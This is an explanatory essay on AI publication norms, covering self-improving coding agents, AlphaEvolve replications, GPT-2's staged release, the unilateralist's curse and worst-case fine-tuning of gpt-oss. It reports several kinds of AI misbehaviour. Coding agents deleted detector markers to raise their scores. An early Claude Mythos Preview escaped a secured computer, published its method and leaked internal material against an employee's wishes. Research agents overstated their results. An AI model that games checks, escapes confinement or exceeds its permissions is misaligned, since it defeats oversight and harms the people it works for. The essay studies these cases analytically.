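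The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding a test therefore reduces cheating but does not prevent it. They found the cheat by reading the recorded changes, which is practical when two edits lead to a suspicious score but would be much harder after thousands of edits to code that no person wrote.

With the paper, the team released the program, its prompts and the complete model outputs from the experiments. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository includes a warning that the program runs untrusted, model-written code, and that this code is unlikely to be malicious but could be destructive. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger coding agents could help people write harmful software. They judge that the research benefits outweigh the risks, but they give no estimate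 of either there.

Their judgement was reasonable for 2025. The code is of little use without a capable language model, and the experiments used hosted models whose providers could cut off a user. Similar programs already existed, so releasing this one added little risk. But the code is now permanently available, and the models people can connect to it keep improving. If someone connects it to a strong open-weight model, no provider can withdraw access.

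### Successors that can edit more of themselves

Other groups soon built on the published code and ideas. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses a parent by its descendants' success instead of its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that share their experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continued the series.

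The most important change came in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta that shares two authors with the original paper. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test logs into instructions for the next change. The new version puts this procedure inside the code that the agent can edit, so the agent can also change how it looks for improvements. This matters outside programming, where getting better at a task, such as writing poetry, does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

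The researchers tested the idea on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and on writing the reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents had not seen during the search.

| System | Predicting paper acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
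| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The first zero is misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and part of the early gain came from fixing this. The lead over the hand-adapted version is also not statistically significant. The stronger result is that the skill of improving agents carried over to a new subject. The researchers took the part of an agent that makes improvements, which had evolved on the two tasks above, and had it build agents for grading mathematics solutions. In 50 rounds it raised the score from zero to 0.62, while the starting version produced no gain. The evolved code kept a record of past results and notes on what had failed, neither of which the researchers had designed.

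The researchers say they have not shown that improvement speeds up or continues without limit. The language model stays frozen, and in the main experiments people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents. The team published the code and logs with a warning about untrusted code, and Mintlify reproduces the warning in its documentation.

### AlphaEvolve, whose code Google kept back

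Google DeepMind published a paper on the method behind AlphaEvolve, which it announced in the same month, but did not release the code. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, scores the results and builds on the best ones, but it works on a program that the user supplies and does not rewrite itself. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 14 May that AlphaEvolve had matched the best known solutions in about three-quarters of more than 50 open mathematical problems, and that Google planned to give academics early access.

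A programmer created a repository for an open reimplementation the next day, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. By 20 May, *OpenEvolve* (2025) had reported a near match on one of Google's showcase problems, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.635, and OpenEvolve reached 2.634.

This was a weak test because the problem is easy to score and Google's paper had given the target. When progress stalled, OpenEvolve's developer also changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, and the system then found a solution that used them. alfredclwong (2025), a programmer who criticised this manual help, built another version and reported beating OpenEvolve's result. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, also open source, later set a new record on the problem after trying only 150 candidate programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) notes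 that another system, ThetaEvolve, equalled or set records on some of the problems using open-weight models.

Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and general availability on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). By then, free versions of the method had been available for more than 13 months.

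Withholding the code barely slowed the spread of the method because the method is a short, simple loop around models that anyone can rent, and the paper described it well enough. Google did keep what is hard to copy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a circuit design the system produced, which went into Google's next generation of AI chips. A user of OpenEvolve could not repeat that without an advanced chip design to start from and the means to test changes to it.

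### How the built systems differ from the idealised agent

Testing lets the Darwin Gödel Machine use improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore because it could not prove that they help. But a test measures only part of what people want, as the deleted markers showed. Requiring proof guards against mistakes in pursuing a goal, but not by itself against a badly chosen one. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the detector's score could have proved that deleting the markers was an improvement.

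The same limit applies to both designs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that self-editing alone cannot enable a system to solve kinds of problem that were beyond the resources it draws on. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, those resources include the frozen model and the feedback from tests.

The idealised agent also has a utility function that covers everything it cares about for the rest of its existence. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a benchmark score, which a separate program calculates after the agent finishes its work. The score determines which agents have descendants, but nothing requires an agent to want a high score.

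The language model inside the agent might still have stable preferences, but the evidence is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that when models chose between many pairs of outcomes, the choices of larger models fitted a single scale of value more closely. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about values changed with the format of the question. Even consistent answers would not show that a model acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers, so *Utility Engineering* is better evidence that models have consistent opinions than that they behave like the idealised agent.

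A Gödel machine's proofs also protect its goal, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its goal only because the researchers prevented the agents from modifying the scoring program. Behaviour that the score doesn't measure can drift from one generation to the next, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify such faults. The Hyperagents researchers want future versions to modify the evaluation process too. An agent that could do this would have no proof or outside test to keep its goal fixed.

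People decided to publish the Darwin Gödel Machine's recipe, and the machine has no reason to keep it secret because its score does not depend on how many copies exist. The rational machine in the LessWrong argument does have a reason for secrecy.

A more capable system has since published dangerous information without being asked. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected users. In a test of an early version, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge, and it did both. According to Anthropic, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. In a separate incident, an early version put internal technical material on a public site against the wishes of the employee it was working for.

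Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to complete tasks, not steps towards a hidden goal, and it has not seen equally severe behaviour in the final version. It also points out that the model never reached its own weights. The early version therefore disclosed a dangerous technique but not a recipe for itself, and the disclosure brought no benefit that anyone had requested. An agent that guarded its advantages, as the idealised one does, would have kept the technique secret.

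The incident also shows that a developer can lose control of a release decision while a model is still in internal use, because a model with internet access can publish things itself. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally, partly because its automated tests did not reproduce long working sessions on networked computers.

### Automated research instead of a self-rewriting agent

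In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people who worry about self-improving AI should look at the automation of AI research rather than at a single agent rewriting itself. This research consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments. As developers automate more of them, progress can speed up without any one system that improves itself or has long-term goals.

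The systems in this section mostly fit that description. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools around a model that another company had trained. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Google's Gemini model by 1 per cent, according to *Google's DeepMind Announces AlphaEvolve, an LLM-Based AI Agent for the Hard Problems*. That is a small gain in one part of a much larger research effort. But Drexler's argument does not show that the process is safe, because a company can automate its research with general-purpose agents, such as the early version of Mythos.

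OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by late 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports.

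Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind was more cautious in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress.

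Agents have done much worse when asked to come up with good research themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach,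 so the rejections are weaker evidence than the faults recorded in the logs.

Together, these results suggest that AI did a large share of the work in AI research but contributed few of the most important ideas. That may be changing. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

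If Drexler is right, keeping a recipe secret protects less than the LessWrong argument assumed. The ability to improve AI is spread across models, computers, test systems and skilled staff, and a published loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine supplies only a small part of it. The most important thing to withhold would be a model good at research, because it could do the work of many of the skilled staff a group lacks.

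### Whether self-improving AI is inevitable

Jeff Clune, an author of both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents papers, has co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune accepts that the dangers are serious but expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to material scarcity, to outweigh them. He also believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it well. He adds that the same methods can make AI safer, for instance by automatically searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

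The inevitability argument is convincing for simple self-improvement loops. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper cites another group that was building a self-editing coding agent at the same time, and the first copy of AlphaEvolve took less than a week. If Sakana AI had published nothing, others would probably have published something similar within months.

The argument is less convincing for automating AI research as a whole. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the debate should be about how this will happen, not whether, because every leading American laboratory plans to do it. But these companies or their governments could still change those plans. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that the company says it does not know how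 to achieve full self-improvement safely. OpenAI also paused some of its training work after a security incident, so delay is possible even in a competitive industry. Some American legislators have proposed banning self-improving AI.

Even if someone is certain to build such a system eventually, the date matters, because a researcher who brings it forward by a year leaves everyone a year less to work out how to control the system. Belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling, as Schmidhuber's prediction could be.

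Clune's argument therefore holds only if careful researchers improve safety enough to outweigh the risk of speeding up development. The essay's best evidence is the work on finding faults in existing models, but researchers can do that without building a system that improves itself. The argument also supports building self-improving AI more than publishing the code, since anyone who wants careful developers to build it first has a reason to keep their methods from careless ones.

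## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the first publication norms

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages to give other people time to prepare for it. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February, it published only the smallest of four versions. It published the largest, on 5 November. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was weak by the standards of 2026, but the argument over it led to some of the first publication norms for AI.

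GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the largest version wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. People could already do all of this by hand, but the model would make it much cheaper. OpenAI called its release decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

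The table gives the size of each version in parameters, another word for weights.

| Version | Release in 2019 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| 355 million | May | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| 774 million | August | A report on the first six months and a template contract for sharing models |
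| 1.5 billion | 5 November | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Shevlane notes in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that the GPT-2 release looked at first like a partial release, because the announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI began to call it a staged release in May. By then it was considering how easily each version produced coherent text, how soon others would publish similar models, and the demand for beneficial uses.

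### The research partners

OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its text, and the University of Oregon looked for bias.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises OpenAI's contract with its partners. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting the manuscript to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

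These terms gave the company a say over research into its own product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access during a staged release. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results.

### The tests OpenAI relied on

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell surveys. In the early ones, GPT-2 continued a *New York Times* article and a person picked the most readable results. In one group of respondents, 72 per cent found the generated articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones. OpenAI said in August that findings like this made it more cautious.

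A later survey used no human editor, to imitate automated disinformation. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest.

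The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said the small increase made it more inclined to release the largest. This was weak support for release, because Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The largest version also received 19 perfect scores, compared with 14 for the second largest, and a propagandist can pick the best outputs. OpenAI was also comparing the model with one it had already released in August. A developer that judges each stage against the previous one can reach a dangerous model through a series of small steps.

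The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on right-wing extremist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models produced propaganda that mostly kept to the ideology and vocabulary of the source. Fine-tuning also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's first detector, a simple statistical program, was right 88 per cent of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74 per cent on text from the largest. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The detector OpenAI released in November reached about 95 per cent on the largest version. OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more.

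An accuracy of 95 per cent is too low when few posts are machine-written. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine text catches 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 human posts, so only 16 per cent of the posts it flags are machine-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, 91 per cent are. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other evidence, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

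OpenAI also watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. It found no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method would miss sophisticated criminals and governments, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The monitoring therefore provided reasonable evidence about amateurs but little about the groups best able to run a disinformation campaign.

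### The people who copied it

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that copying the model would mean renting 80 graphics chips for a month at a cost of about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

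Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to try to replicate GPT-2. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the project took about 200 hours and cost Leahy €600 to €800, because a Google research programme supplied the expensive computing for free. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to.

Many people replied, and OpenAI staff discussed the decision with Leahy, who still thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little harm. The decision changed because of the argument that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers would by then need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. If they ridiculed or overtook anyone who delayed a release, everybody would have a reason to rush.

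Leahy lost little by withholding the model, because it turned out to be a poor copy of GPT-2. It scored 43.79 on a standard test of text prediction, where lower is better, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. In an *Addendum*, Leahy judged it less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, but thought others might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models, published a working copy of the largest version of GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided, and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests. It argued that withholding the model was pointless because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

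From then on, anyone could download a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding. Withholding it for the last ten weeks or so could do little to prevent misuse, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

### What critics said, and the replies

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. EFF, a digital rights group, took no side on the decision but warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Outsiders could test OpenAI's claims about danger, though not its motives. In February, OpenAI had published samples but no study of misuse. The surveys and detection figures that came later answer part of EFF's complaint, but OpenAI made the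 original decision without them.

The replication argument was stronger, and OpenAI had partly conceded it in the announcement. It knew that other researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 in some form. Several of these groups were also cautious. Hugging Face decided against publishing a large model, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the larger versions of Grover, a fake news generator they had built to study defences.

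Both student copies relied on free computing from Google. An ordinary spammer could not count on that, so the delay probably kept the model from some low-budget users for six months. This protection was bound to be temporary. Willison (2026) cites a calculation that training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026.

Researchers also objected to losing access. Howard pointed out that a government planning to interfere in an election could afford $100,000, whereas small organisations trying to detect the interference could not. Shevlane found that OpenAI prioritised preventing the model's spread over giving researchers access when the two conflicted, and relied mainly on its own monitoring. Many researchers thought they could have found the risks faster by studying the model. The partnerships gave four institutions access, but each contract took extensive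 negotiation.

The best defence of the decision was that it set a precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that progress in AI would be sustainable only if researchers considered the misuse of what they released. A developer that practises on a weak model can make its mistakes while they do little harm. But if the public hears the practice as a warning, people may remember it as a false alarm and ignore the next one. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarises a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to betting on financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still lose money by misjudging when.

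### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy and the Brown students faced nearly the same choice, and the more optimistic side in effect decided for both, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that the curse leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone wants only the common good.

Suppose that releasing a model would in fact do more harm than good, and that $N$ groups have it. Each group judges the risk independently and has a probability $p$ of wrongly concluding that release is safe. One group holds back with probability $1-p$, and all of them hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

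$$P(\text{release}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| Groups that have the model | Chance of release if $p = 0.1$ | Chance of release if $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

If any one of ten groups can release a harmful capability, it will probably be released even if each group is right 90 per cent of the time. If a majority of the ten had to agree, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

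*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, in which the winner has bid more than anyone else thought the item was worth and so may well have paid too much.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages acting alone when others in the same position would not act. They consider three ways to follow it. Groups can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, as Leahy did by announcing the plan and inviting objections. A group can defer to a shared rule or institution even if it is still convinced it is right. Or it can treat the others' restraint as evidence against its own judgement.

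Learning what other groups have concluded can greatly change a decision. Suppose a release is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each group judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. A group that thinks the release is safe should be 90 per cent confident. Its confidence should drop to 50 per cent if it learns that one other group disagrees, and to 10 per cent if a second does.

These results depend on the groups making independent mistakes. If all ten rely on the same flawed study, they will all be right or all wrong, and the chance of release stays at 10 per cent. The groups must also be able to find one another. OpenAI reported that this was difficult in 2019, because it often did not know whom to contact about unpublished models, and talking about them meant revealing commercial secrets.

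The unilateralist's curse can also block useful releases. If each of ten groups can veto a beneficial release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will block it 65 per cent of the time. A norm of conformity can also silence a lone researcher who is right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The principle is most convincing when a mistaken release would do severe and permanent harm and a mistaken delay would do little.

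GPT-2 is a better example of how the unilateralist's curse works than of the harm it can cause. If six groups had the model and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would was 47 per cent. Students at Brown did publish, but nobody has shown that their release hurt anyone, so they may have been right to do it.

### From one decision to general norms

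Researchers then tried to work out rules that did not depend on one company's judgement. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) began by explaining why people disagreed. Some thought misuse was the greater risk, while others feared that secrecy would concentrate power. They also disagreed about whether restrictions work when others can build the same system, and about how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Someone who thought GPT-2 was harmless could still support the staged release if they expected a dangerous model within a few years.

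Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted the field to agree on what the release options are, when to use each, what process to follow, who decides, and who manages and pays for it all. They noted that researchers already published selectively, often leaving out code or data for practical or commercial reasons. A recognised process would make it harder for a laboratory to use safety as an excuse for secrecy. They also suggested assessing risks before a project begins, when researchers can still choose another direction. This is difficult for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody knows in advance.

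*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute took their arguments from computer security. OpenAI had called its plan "responsible disclosure", and one of the Brown students objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's main factors to a typical software flaw and to machine-written disinformation.

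| Factor | Software flaw | Machine-written disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Some governments could, but many weaker groups could not |
| Can attackers use what is published? | Easily, if it includes working attack code | Easily, if it includes trained weights |
| Do defenders learn something they need? | Yes, the location of the flaw | Less, because large platforms have their own AI researchers |
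| Is there an effective remedy? | Usually a patch | Detectors make mistakes, and attackers can train models to evade them |
| Can the remedy spread quickly? | Often, through automatic updates | No, because people would have to change how they judge what they read |

Publication matters most to people of middling ability, who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion alone does not settle whether to publish.

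They also rejected the common argument that a paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This question prevents the self-fulfilling reasoning that weakened restraint in the Gödel machine dispute, but it should not extend to things that are already public. By November 2019 a copy of GPT-2 was available to download, and ignoring that would have overstated the danger of releasing the original.

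OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI in June 2019. In 2021 the Partnership issued six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- **Researchers** should disclose more about their work in their papers and make it normal to discuss its consequences.
- **Research leaders** should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identify harmful ones.
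- **Conferences and journals** should make attention to consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already begun requiring authors in 2020 to include a broader impact statement covering the possible harms and benefits of their work. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist, which later gained a question about safeguards for releasing models and data with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" is not grounds for rejection. Authors have to consider the question, but usually only after they have finished the research, which is later than Whittlestone and Ovadya or the Partnership recommended.

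### What lasted

Outside testing before release continued after GPT-2 and became common among large developers. Developers also commonly adopted the kind of short document OpenAI published with GPT-2 to describe the model's limits and biases, which grew into the much longer system cards of later years. Publishing a model one size at a time did not become standard. Solaiman found in 2023 that some researchers still recommended staged release but that there was no agreed timetable, since serious research on social effects can take weeks to years.

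OpenAI made the larger change in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 as a hosted service instead of publishing its weights. This let the company monitor use directly rather than search public forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI later said this approach had let it measure and reduce harm better than a hands-off one would have, but admitted that it had responded slowly to kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

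Developers then began to build more safeguards into their products before release. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, added filters and wrote frontier safety frameworks. GPT-2 had none of these, so delay was almost the only precaution available to OpenAI. With safeguards, developers could release much more capable models to the public immediately and correct some faults afterwards. They came to withhold models only as a last resort, when they did not yet trust the safeguards, as with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

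## Open weights from gpt-oss (2025) to Kimi K3 (2026)

OpenAI kept its best language models on its own servers after GPT-2, but other companies continued to publish weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. Once anyone can get such a model, the developer of the next one can argue that publishing it adds little danger. Whether that is true depends on how much the new model adds to what people can already do.

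### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the misuse an open model makes possible beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, allow. It gives six steps for assessing this risk and applies them to the automated search for software flaws.

| Step | Their assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws faster |
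| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, pay people who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw is not enough |
| Evidence of extra risk | They knew of no criminals who had used open models successfully for this, and closed models are also hard to police because searching for flaws is often legitimate |
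| Ease of defence | Models improve defenders' tools too, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not greatly change the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that it was high for faked sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop and bypass its safeguards. Such images had already clearly harmed victims.

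The assumptions in the last row looked much less safe by 2026, when models could carry out long attacks on their own. A developer can repeat the assessment as models improve, but it cannot withdraw weights it published based on an earlier assessment. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that their framework does not settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

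Small increments can also add up. Let $R_0$ be the risk before any release and $R_i$ the risk after the $i$-th. If each developer counts only its own contribution, the contributions of $n$ developers sum to

$$(R_1-R_0)+(R_2-R_1)+\dots+(R_n-R_{n-1}) = R_n-R_0$$

If a rule let each developer's release raise an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack by up to 2 percentage points, ten releases could raise it by 20 points without anyone breaking the rule. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2019, when it compared each size of GPT-2 with the one before. The problem is harder to solve with many developers because none of them is responsible for the total. A fixed limit on how dangerous any open model may be would prevent this build-up if all developers accepted it.

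### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one has 117 billion weights and fits on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers retrained the model to find out how harmful it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused harmful requests, and the paper argues that this misses the main danger, because an attacker can retrain the model. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could alter a model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

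The team used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests cut refusals to almost zero and left its other abilities intact. The team then trained one version on specialist biology material with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release either version.

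The team compared the results with two standards. The first was the "High" level in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this level, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too. The second was a marginal standard, based on whether gpt-oss would outperform an updated DeepSeek-R1 and two newer Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

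On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of its improvement came from removing refusals and using the browser. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1.

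Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. It scored slightly below o3 on professional-level exercises, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The retrained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of public code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

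OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open models.

That second finding depended heavily on timing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that R1 was initially the main open model in the comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work. Both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. Their release reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making it less capable. When releases are judged by marginal risk, a series of small increases in risk can therefore go unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

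### The outside review and the limits of the test

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. As a result, the researchers added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training data on that skill.

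One urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not adopt was to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best result. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little further gain. The reviewers commented on how OpenAI estimated the danger, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model. It published the recommendations it rejected and its reasons, so outsiders can judge whether the omissions mattered.

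The test may have underestimated the worst case because the training dataset was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also gave the model only simple tools. Better tools can help a great deal, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed, and people can keep building them for gpt-oss as long as copies exist.

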